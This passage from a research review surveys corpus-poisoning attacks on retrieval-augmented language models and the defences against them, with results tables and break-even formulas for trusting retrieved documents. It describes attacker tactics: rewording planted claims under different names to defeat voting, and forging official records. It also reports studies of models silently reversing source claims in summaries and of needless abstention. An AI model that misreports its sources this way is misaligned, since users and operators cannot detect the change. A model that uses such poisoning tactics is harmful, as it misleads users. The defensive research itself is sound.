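Several weak sources that agree can rightly outweigh a strong one if they are independent. On a four-option question, a source with 40% accuracy should multiply the odds of its answer by 2. Five independent sources of that quality should multiply them by 2⁵, or 32, while one source with 90% accuracy should multiply them by 27. But if all five pages are copies of one original, together they should multiply the odds only by 2.

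Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting one from a social media account, then strengthened the social media side in three ways. The results table shows how far each change moved the models' preferences on average.

| Change to the social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Second copy of the table, from a different account | 33.9 points |
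| Second copy of the table, from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One copy of the table, naming two accounts | 6.2 points |

Adding a second copy of the social media version made all 13 models prefer it, even when the copy came from the same account and so provided no new evidence. Attributing a single table to two accounts had little effect, although it provided the same support as two separate tables. The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared rather than how many sources supported it.

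An instruction to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B to reduce this loss:

loss = 0.2 × KL(original on C, trained on C) + 0.8 × KL(original on C, trained on C′)

C is a prompt with two conflicting tables, and C′ is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities are from the original model's. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second trains it to answer as if the table were not repeated.

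The training used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, but its effect carried over to government agencies and social media accounts. When those two kinds of source disagreed, the training and an instruction to consider credibility together cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points. In a comparison between government and unattributed tables, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

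The repeated tables in these experiments were exact copies, which ordinary software could have removed before the model read them. But an attacker can reword a claim and publish each version under a different name, so the pages look like independent sources. That would also undermine defences based on voting across documents, which work only if most of the votes are independent.

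## Limiting how much any one document counts

Source labels and skeptical instructions help only if the model acts on them. Other defences change the system around the model so that a planted document's persuasiveness matters less. They give each document a single vote, remove documents that look out of place, or stop one document from affecting how the model reads the others. Several still rely on the model's own knowledge at some point.

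### One document, one vote

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the retrieved documents together, so a claim in one document can affect how the model treats the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that has the model answer the question from each document separately, or reply that it doesn't know, and then combines the answers. If a planted document says the true answer is outdated, the model can still give a wrong answer from that document, but it doesn't see the claim while reading the others.

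Voting comes with a simple guarantee. Suppose that c honest documents lead the model to the right answer, w lead it to the most common wrong answer, and an attacker plants t documents. If planted documents only add votes, the worst case is that all t support that wrong answer. The right answer still wins if

c > w + t, or equivalently c − w > t

But a retriever returns a fixed number of documents, so each planted one that gets in pushes an honest one out. In the worst case, every displaced document supported the right answer, which then wins only if

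c − t > w + t, or equivalently c − w > 2t

In this example, a system retrieves ten documents for the question about the first animal in orbit. Six of them, including the one ranked eighth, lead to the answer Laika. Two mistaken ones lead to Albert II, and the two lowest-ranked give no answer. The table shows the votes for Laika first, then those for Albert II.

| Planted documents | Votes only added | Lowest-ranked documents displaced | Laika documents displaced |
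|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–3 | 6–3 | 5–3 |
| 2 | 6–4 | 6–4 | 4–4 |
| 3 | 6–5 | 5–5 | 3–5 |

Laika's lead of four is enough against three planted documents in the first case, two in the second and one in the third. A new document normally displaces the lowest-ranked honest document, so Xiang and colleagues set aside the t lowest-ranked documents and require a lead of more than t among the rest. The stricter condition covers an attacker who can choose which documents to alter.

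The guarantee holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. However, the defence counts reworded copies of one claim as separate votes.

Written answers are harder to count than multiple-choice ones, because "Laika" and "it was the dog Laika" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword once per answer, drops the rare ones, and has the model answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any documents. With ten documents, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the answers that were not abstentions, so if eight documents produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers. Another version adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each document separately, so no document can contribute more than 1 to any word's total.

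The table shows results for Mistral 7B with one planted document among ten, using keywords for the written answers. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the researchers could prove that no planted document, whatever its content, would make the answer wrong.

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PoisonedRAG | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, multiple choice | 81% | not reported | 71% |
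| News questions, written answer | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Natural Questions, written answer | 61% | 64% | 26% |

Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under a real attack, partly because the proof is conservative. When too many keywords are close to the threshold, the procedure stops and counts the question as unprotected. The calculation also requires the clean documents and the right answer, so operators can use it to rate a system on a test set but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

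### Questions that need two documents

Suppose a user asks where the first animal to orbit the Earth was launched from. One page says that Laika was the first and flew on Sputnik 2, and another says that Sputnik 2 took off from Baikonur. Neither page alone answers the question, so the model may abstain on both when it reads them separately. A planted page that answers the whole question with a false launch site could then be the only source of a vote.

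In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran RobustRAG on three small models with no attack. RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA, where many questions require information from more than one page. It lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points on Natural Questions and by at most 7 on MS-MARCO.

RobustRAG can put several documents in each group and give each group a vote, but this weakens the guarantee. Pairing ten documents by rank leaves only five votes, and one planted document can corrupt its pair's vote. If a question needs two pages and they are in random positions, they would end up in the same pair only one time in nine. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into steps and voting on each step, but leave this for future work.

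### TrustRAG and AstuteRAG

Filtering defences try to remove planted documents before the model answers. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *TrustRAG* that an attacker who generates several documents for one question usually produces near-copies. In the first stage, TrustRAG sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their vectors and looks for a suspiciously tight one. It then measures how much wording the documents in that cluster share and deletes the cluster if the overlap is high. Otherwise it keeps the documents, because the cluster may contain one planted document and several legitimate ones.

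In the second stage, the model writes a passage about the question from memory. It compares this passage with the remaining documents, groups those that agree, and discards those that seem irrelevant or malicious. It then answers from whichever source it judges more reliable, its own knowledge or the retrieved information.

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which inspired the second stage, has no separate clustering step. The model first writes a passage from memory, or declines if it has no reliable information. The software labels each passage as memory or retrieved text. The model then groups passages that agree, proposes an answer for each group, and chooses the best-supported one. In one example, the passage written from memory gave the wrong actor for a role in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*, but the model chose the right one because four retrieved pages agreed on it.

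Wang and colleagues designed AstuteRAG to handle ordinary search errors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pages from Google Search, it raised accuracy from 55.5% to 61.7%. When the model's answers with and without retrieval conflicted and one of them was right, the answer without retrieval was correct 47.4% of the time, so always trusting the same source would have been right only about half the time. AstuteRAG chose correctly in about 80% of these cases.

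Zhou and colleagues compared the defences on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows PoisonedRAG's success rate as the share of planted documents grew. The 20% row represents a single planted document.

| Share planted | No defence | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG | TrustRAG, first stage only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 11% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 18% | 2% | 1% |
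| 60% | 97% | 63% | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 24% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 29% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering did little against a single planted document, which has no copies to give it away. The second stage then provided most of the protection, and that stage depends on what the model knows. (AstuteRAG's results on MS-MARCO are harder to use, because the paper prints exactly the same figures for a different defence on HotpotQA, which suggests a copying error.)

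Surprisingly, TrustRAG answered 67% of HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was planted, while the model answered only 38% correctly with no documents. Writing out a passage first may help the model recall more. Some HotpotQA questions also have only two plausible answers, so a model that rejects the planted one is left with the right one. Rejecting a planted answer to an open-ended question would not reveal the correct one.

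### A filter with conditions attached

Quan and colleagues also use agreement among documents, but they measure it inside a separate language model that the attacker can't query. Their defence, RAGSentinel, records how adding each document to the question changes that model's internal state. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. It then discards the documents furthest from the others and passes on at most half of the retrieved set.

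Their theorem guarantees that the model receives only honest documents under three main assumptions: planted documents make up less than half of those retrieved, the honest documents change the internal state in similar ways, and every planted document differs from every honest one by at least a minimum amount. The guarantee therefore depends on the content of the planted documents, unlike RobustRAG's. The researchers acknowledge that some false documents may not differ enough from honest ones.

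The conditions turn out to be very strict. Let D be the distance between the centre of the honest documents and the centre of the planted ones, and let Δ be the largest distance between any two honest documents. After the filter subtracts the average, the honest centre is tD/k from zero, where k is the number of documents retrieved. The theorem requires this to be greater than kΔ/(k − 2t), which means that

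D > k²Δ / (t(k − 2t))

With one planted document among ten, D must be more than 12.5 times Δ. Honest pages vary in length, detail and relevance, so few real searches are likely to meet that condition.

The experiments support the filter better than the theorem does. With one planted document among ten, attacks on the filter succeeded 3% to 11% of the time across three models, three datasets and three kinds of attack. Attacks on TrustRAG succeeded 7% to 27% of the time in the same tests. The filter also removed useful text. With no attack, it cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MS-MARCO from 86% to 72%, though it did not reduce Mistral 7B's accuracy on the same dataset.

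### Blocking attention between documents

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text as they process each token. When a prompt contains several documents, the model's internal representation of a later document can therefore depend on an earlier one. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) prevent this in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* by restricting attention so that the model processes each document using only the instructions and that document's own earlier text. The model can still draw on all the earlier text when it processes the question and generates the answer, so it can combine facts from several documents.

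The table shows attack success rates for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions. RAGDefender is a separate filter that looks for similarities among planted documents.

| Planted documents | No defence | Blocked attention | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 16% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 43% | 20% | 14% |

Blocking attention worked best against a single planted document, where the filter was weakest. Even there, accuracy rose only from 33% to 37%, so most of the false answers it prevented did not become correct ones. With no attack, blocking lowered accuracy until the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model to work with it. Like the activation control described earlier, blocking requires access to the model's internals.

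Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a planted document distort how the model processes honest ones. They show that this can happen, but it can't explain the result in the first row of the table. In that test, the planted document came last, and this kind of model processes each piece of text using only what came before it, so the planted document could not have affected how the model processed the honest ones. The benefit in that test must have come from preventing the model from using the honest documents when processing the planted one, or from some other effect of the change.

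### Rankings in RAG Security Bench

Zhang and colleagues sorted the defences in RAG Security Bench into three groups. "Process-optimized" defences change the prompts or the steps of the system, detection defences look for suspicious text, and the one hybrid, TrustRAG, does both. The table averages results on Natural Questions for the seven attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong answer.

| Defence | Type | Attack success | Accuracy |
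|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% | 14% |
| Rewording the question | Process | 79% | 12% |
| Perplexity check | Detection | 78% | 14% |
| Vector-length check | Detection | 78% | 14% |
| AstuteRAG | Process | 52% | 40% |
| InstructRAG | Process | 50% | 45% |
| RobustRAG | Process | 27% | 43% |
| TrustRAG | Hybrid | 4% | 71% |

The detection methods had almost no effect. A perplexity check flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, but planted documents written by a language model are usually fluent. Zhou and colleagues also found that the perplexity scores of genuine and planted documents overlapped heavily. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the documents support its answer, worked much better against attacks meant to force a refusal than against attacks meant to produce a false answer.

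TrustRAG led by so much partly because, in most of these attacks, nearly all the retrieved documents were planted and many were near-copies, which its clustering handles best. RobustRAG still cut attack success by about two thirds, even though its guarantee did not apply with so few honest documents. The model may have rejected some false claims when it read them separately or when it answered from the final keywords.

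AstuteRAG did much worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' tests, where attacks against it succeeded only 29% of the time even when every document was planted. The two studies used different models, and AstuteRAG's performance against DenialRAG varied widely between models.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these figures come from attacks that were not designed to beat a particular defence. RobustRAG's certified accuracy is the exception, because it holds for any attack that plants a given number of documents.

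Quan and colleagues wrote three attacks against separate parts of RAGSentinel, one of which chose planted documents close to the centre of the group. These raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from about 8% to 11%. The attacker knew the method but had no access to the separate model that measures the documents. An operator may well choose a public model for this, so an attacker could try to guess which one.

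Dekel and colleagues tested one attacker who had read the honest documents and another who revised the planted document after seeing the system's reply. Blocked attention still did better than ordinary attention against both. When Zhou and colleagues varied the style and reasoning of the planted documents, TrustRAG kept attack success below 10%, but they did not optimise the documents to evade its clustering. An attacker who knew about TrustRAG might plant just one document on a subject the model knows little about.

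### Outnumbered or missing evidence

A voting system has no defence in principle once planted documents outnumber those with the right answer. RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten documents were planted. RAGSentinel failed slightly earlier. Its attack success rate overtook its accuracy when about four in ten documents were planted, although honest documents were still in the majority. Blocked attention doesn't limit how many documents support a false answer, so the model can still follow the majority. TrustRAG and AstuteRAG can recover by using the model's memory if it contains the answer.

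A single relevant document can be just as difficult. If one genuine page and one planted page each produce an answer and the other eight produce none, RobustRAG's threshold falls low enough for keywords from both to pass. The model then has to choose between them, which voting was supposed to make unnecessary. TrustRAG's first stage would probably keep both pages and leave the choice to the model's memory. RAGSentinel might discard the genuine page because it would differ from the eight irrelevant ones.

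When the retrieved documents don't contain the right answer, the system can search again. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) has the model list the competing answers, identify a fact that would decide between them, and search for it. The model answers or abstains after at most two searches. Software releases an answer only if the cited pages include an authoritative record that supports it, directly or through a linked record.

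The researchers tested this on 48 cases about where an archive had stored an item. The cases were invented, so the model could not answer from memory. The first documents supported a false answer, and the official record was elsewhere in the collection.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| Ordinary follow-up searches | 38 | 1 | 9 |
| TrustRAG | 0 | 24 | 24 |
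| RobustRAG | 0 | 48 | 0 |

TrustRAG and RobustRAG could not have found the right answer, since neither searches again. The same model solved 38 cases with ordinary follow-up queries, so most of the improvement came from searching again. Socrates-RAG did better only on cases that needed two searches, solving 21 of 24 while ordinary follow-up queries solved 14. It used what it learned from the first search to write the second query, while the ordinary queries often retrieved more copies of the false claim. However, it generated almost twice as much text.

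Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted to the method. The planted pages repeated one false claim, but an attacker who knew the release rule could try to forge an official record instead.

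## When skepticism should be the default

Skeptical instructions, source labels and voting all make a model answer fewer questions correctly when nobody is attacking. Whether they are still worth using by default depends mostly on how well the model can answer questions on the subject without retrieved documents, and on how often planted documents reach it.

### The break-even point

The threshold given earlier for the adjustable controls becomes simpler if a planted document always produces a wrong answer. Let a be the model's accuracy from memory, c its accuracy with honest documents, and q the chance that a question's documents include a planted one. Always following the documents then beats always answering from memory when

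(1 − q)c > a, or equivalently q < 1 − a/c

With c = 0.95, a model that can answer 80% of questions from memory should follow its documents unless attackers reach more than about 16% of them. If it can answer only 20%, the threshold rises to about 79%. So skepticism helps most on subjects the model knows well, even though planted documents are most dangerous on unfamiliar ones.

Recent models do not always fail when the context is false, which raises the threshold. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 answered 96.0% of questions correctly with no hint, 98.5% with a correct hint and 86.1% with a misleading one. By the fuller formula, reading the hints improves its overall accuracy unless more than about 20% of them are misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as GPT-5.5 with no hint and with a correct hint, but only 73.1% with a misleading one, so its threshold is lower, at about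 8%.

### Chosen targets, unequal errors and abstention

The calculation assumes that poisoning is random, but attackers choose which questions to target. Suppose they target 20 questions out of 10,000. With a = 0.8 and c = 0.95, a model that follows retrieved documents answers about 9,480 questions correctly and a model that relies on memory answers 8,000, so following is better overall. On the 20 targeted questions, however, the first model answers none correctly and the second answers 16. An operator should therefore estimate q separately for subjects that someone has a reason to target, such as medicines or customer service numbers. Any estimate will be rough, because a successful planted document looks like an ordinary one.

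Errors also differ in cost, and the model can decline to answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, award 1 point for a correct answer, deduct 1 for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. To extend this scoring, let a planted answer cost H points instead of 1. Following then beats memory when

q < 2(c − a) / (2c − 1 + H)

and it beats abstention when

q < (2c − 1) / (2c − 1 + H)

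The table gives the highest q at which following is still the best choice, with c = 0.95. The factor of ten is only an illustration.

| Assumptions | a = 0.8 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, no abstention | 16% | 79% |
| Equal errors, abstention allowed | 16% | 47% |
| Planted answer ten times as costly, no abstention | 2.8% | 14% |
| Planted answer ten times as costly, abstention allowed | 2.8% | 8.3% |

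The option to abstain makes no difference when a = 0.8, because answering from memory is better than abstaining. When a = 0.2, answers from memory are wrong so often that the model should abstain once it stops relying on the documents.

### The limit on what memory can rescue

A model does not have to treat every question the same way. If it could recognise every planted document, it would follow the honest ones and use its memory for the rest, with an accuracy of

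(1 − q)c + qa

That is only qa better than always following the document. Skepticism based on memory therefore can't help the model correctly answer a question it could not have answered alone, though it may turn a false answer into an abstention. It can't do even that if the model's memory contains the same mistake as the document.

Huang and colleagues use the term "situated faithfulness" for the ability to answer correctly both when the context is right and when it is wrong. They measure it with the average described earlier. The ceiling of that average is (1 + a)/2, which is the expression above with c = 1 and q = 1/2.

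In their 2024 experiments, they tried two ways of getting closer to that ceiling. In self-guided confidence reasoning, the prompt warned the model that the context might be wrong and left it to weigh the context against its own answer. In the rule-based version, software chose between the two, for example by keeping the model's own answer if the model had assigned it a high enough probability. They also trained Llama 3 8B with a method called CR-DPO. They had the model argue for the right source, then told it the wrong source was right and had it argue for that one. They then trained it to prefer the first argument.

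The table shows average situated faithfulness over six datasets. The ceilings follow from the accuracies in the first column.

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Ordinary prompt | Best untrained method | CR-DPO | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 53.9% | 78.1% | – | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 51.7% | 69.5% | – | 79.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.4% | 51.0% | 58.7% | 62.4% | 73.7% |

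GPT-4o correctly answered 84.1% of questions based on Reddit posts unaided, but only 12.5% with the ordinary prompt after it read a mistaken post. Self-guided reasoning closed about three quarters of the gap between GPT-4o's overall score and the ceiling. It worked less well for Llama, which did better when a rule made the choice. Even CR-DPO closed only half of Llama's gap.

These models are now old, but the weakness in small models reappeared when Zhu and colleagues retested the methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, asking the model to compare both answers explicitly gave lower accuracy than ordinary RAG on four of five datasets. Their own method, SABER, instead has the model reason towards one answer from memory and another from the documents. Two small predictors then use the model's internal activations to estimate whether each answer is correct. SABER returns the answer more likely to be right,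 or abstains if both look unreliable.

When all methods could abstain, SABER answered 65.0% of questions with Llama 3.1 8B and got 16.2% of those answers wrong. Ordinary RAG answered 72.9% and got 36.4% wrong. An operator can adjust SABER's threshold to balance how many questions it answers against how many it gets wrong. But SABER's predictors learned from labelled examples in the same collection of datasets used to test them, so their accuracy on an attacker's unfamiliar document is uncertain.

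*ERA* (2026) describes training a model to abstain when its knowledge is insufficient or contradicts reliable evidence. Abstaining in the second case seems too cautious for many uses, since reliable evidence that contradicts a model's memory often corrects it.

### The costs of distrust

Corrections matter most for facts that have changed since training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including new company heads, football transfers and revised drug labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of open questions about them correctly without search and 91.8% with a fixed set of search results. At those rates, following the documents gives more correct answers than ignoring them unless attackers poison the results for about 75% of questions or more.

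The study also found cases where models needed to read their documents more closely. When Gemma 4 31B had to find the evidence in search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport, all without opening a page. It accepted none when the researchers put the current Wikipedia page in the prompt. Telling the model to distrust its sources would not have fixed these errors.

A model also should not correct private records from memory. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*: software that extracts symptoms from clinical notes should keep what the patient reported, even if it conflicts with medical knowledge.

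Abstaining at every conflict also loses correct answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested three small models instructed to abstain if the context was insufficient. They still answered 41.6% of questions when one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer. A second check compared each answer with the model's answer from memory and abstained if the two differed and the model was confident in the one from memory. This cut the rate to 13.3%, but discarded about half of the correct answers that the models had given from good passages.

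The models' poor memory probably explains much of that loss. Without documents, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading test, so a confident mistake could often lead to a correct passage being rejected. The check may also have treated two wordings of the same answer as a conflict.

Training has a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of abstention, reports tests of models fine-tuned to abstain when their documents lacked the answer. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for a three-billion-parameter model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a seven-billion-parameter model. Part of the drop occurs because the benchmark accepts correct answers from memory, which this training discourages.

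### When models override a source silently

A summary of a disputed document should report what the document claims, whether or not the claim is true. Zahraei and colleagues tested whether models do this when they disagree with the source. They wrote 940 pairs of documents from shared templates. One document in each pair made a claim that models tend to accept, and the other made a conflicting claim. The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer, and calculated

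FaithGap = faithful share on accepted claims − faithful share on conflicting claims

All 22 model versions tested had a positive gap when asked directly for a summary, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, and 66.7% of its summaries were faithful when the claim conflicted with its beliefs. Some unfaithful summaries were refusals or softened versions of the claim, which a reader might notice. The most serious failures stated the opposite of the source without mentioning the change.

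In the 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, the gap grew from 4.2 points after training on example responses to 31.2 points after preference training with DPO. On safety and social topics, silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

The paper's subtitle names alignment training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm, as the cause. The evidence only partly supports this. When the researchers trained their own eight-billion-parameter models without safety data, faithfulness on safety topics after DPO rose by 7.5 points, but the overall gap shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety examples can't account for most of it. In another run, they changed the preference pairs to reward faithful summaries of conflicting claims, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. What the preference data rewarded clearly affected faithfulness, even on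 subjects other than safety.

The same behaviour appeared in question answering, which is closer to RAG. When the researchers asked 19 open models for a one-sentence answer from the document, the gap on safety topics averaged 30.6 points.

A silent override keeps a planted document's false claim from reaching the user, but the user can't tell that the answer departs from its source, and the operator doesn't learn that the collection contains a suspicious document. The model would also suppress a true claim that contradicted something false it had learned in training.

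### Skepticism that the reader can see

These findings count against hidden and indiscriminate skepticism. A model can instead doubt only particular claims and say so. For example, it can report that a page names Albert II as the first animal in orbit while most accounts name Laika. That answer would be faithful by Zahraei and colleagues' measure, and it would give the operator a reason to inspect the page.

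An instruction to report faithfully must still let the model disagree with the source. Zahraei and colleagues told 15 models to report the source faithfully without adding knowledge, opinion or judgment. Most became more faithful, but five became less so. Gemma 3 12B had often reported a claim accurately and added a disclaimer, which the instruction prohibited. Its faithfulness on safety and social topics fell by 26.3 points. A better instruction would ask for the source's claim first and any disagreement separately.

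Disclosure still depends on the model noticing a conflict, so it offers no protection in a data void.

### Defaults for three settings

The table applies the break-even formulas to three kinds of system. The policy library figures are assumptions. The medical figures are GPT-4.1's results on the general health questions described earlier. The news figures are Luna's results on changed facts, which are only a rough substitute for breaking news.

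| Setting | From memory | From honest documents | Break-even, equal errors, no abstention | Break-even, planted answer ten times as costly, abstention allowed | Fallback in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy library | 5% | 95% | 95% | 8% | Abstain |
| Open-web medical search | 88.9% | 98.2% | 9% | 2% | Memory |
| Breaking news | 23.3% | 91.8% | 75% | 8% | Abstain |

An assistant for a company's internal policy library should follow the documents by default. When they don't contain the answer, it should abstain even if it learned one in training, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues' measure of faithfulness requires. A typical notice period, for example, may be wrong for that company.

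The main risk is that an insider makes a small edit to a genuine policy, as with the altered tax deduction described earlier. A skeptical instruction would not help, because the model has no memory of the old figure. Protection has to come from access controls, an edit history and perhaps a second person's approval.

Open-web medical search is the clearest case for skepticism by default. The model can already answer many of the questions without retrieval, anyone can publish a page, and a false answer can injure someone. If the break-even risk of poisoning is 2%, even a small risk justifies checking a surprising claim against what the model learned in training and against official sources. The model should report any disagreement among them to the user.

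This default works badly when medical advice has changed. Walters and colleagues collected facts that standard medical knowledge could not answer, including 62 revisions to US drug labels. A model that relies on its memory could reject a new warning. But an attacker can also imitate such an update, as CorruptRAG does, so the system should look up the regulator's current label. GPT-4.1's high score also comes from only 27 questions, and its memory may be much less reliable on rarer conditions.

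For breaking news, the model should follow current reports and never reject an event merely because it is missing from its training data. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Tow Center, CJR, 2026) discusses a test by Wired hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. ChatGPT denied that the raid had happened. Perplexity also denied it and suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation.

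When the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center concluded that the problem was that the models were inconsistent about when to search. The models may have missed the news rather than disbelieved it, but they still confidently told users that a real event had not happened.

Following the news is risky because false reports arrive alongside true ones. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% correctly when it read only documents that supported the right answer, and 64.6% when outdated pages were added. Its accuracy fell to 34.0% when the researchers also added irrelevant, misleadingly redated and fabricated pages and hid all the web addresses. It had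 scored 35.4% from memory, so the documents no longer gave it any advantage. Qwen3.8-27B fell almost as far, to 34.7%, but this was still better than the 16.7% it scored from memory.

Showing the web addresses raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy to 43.1%, and having it first filter the documents for relevance and reliability raised it to 57.6%. The same filter lowered the score of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%. The false pages were easier to reject because their invented addresses looked suspicious. When the researchers swapped the addresses of true and false pages, accuracy dropped by 23.6 points.

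A news assistant should compare independent outlets and name the source of each claim. In the first minutes after an event, a planted page may fill a data void before any reliable outlet has reported. In that case, the assistant should say it has found no confirmation.
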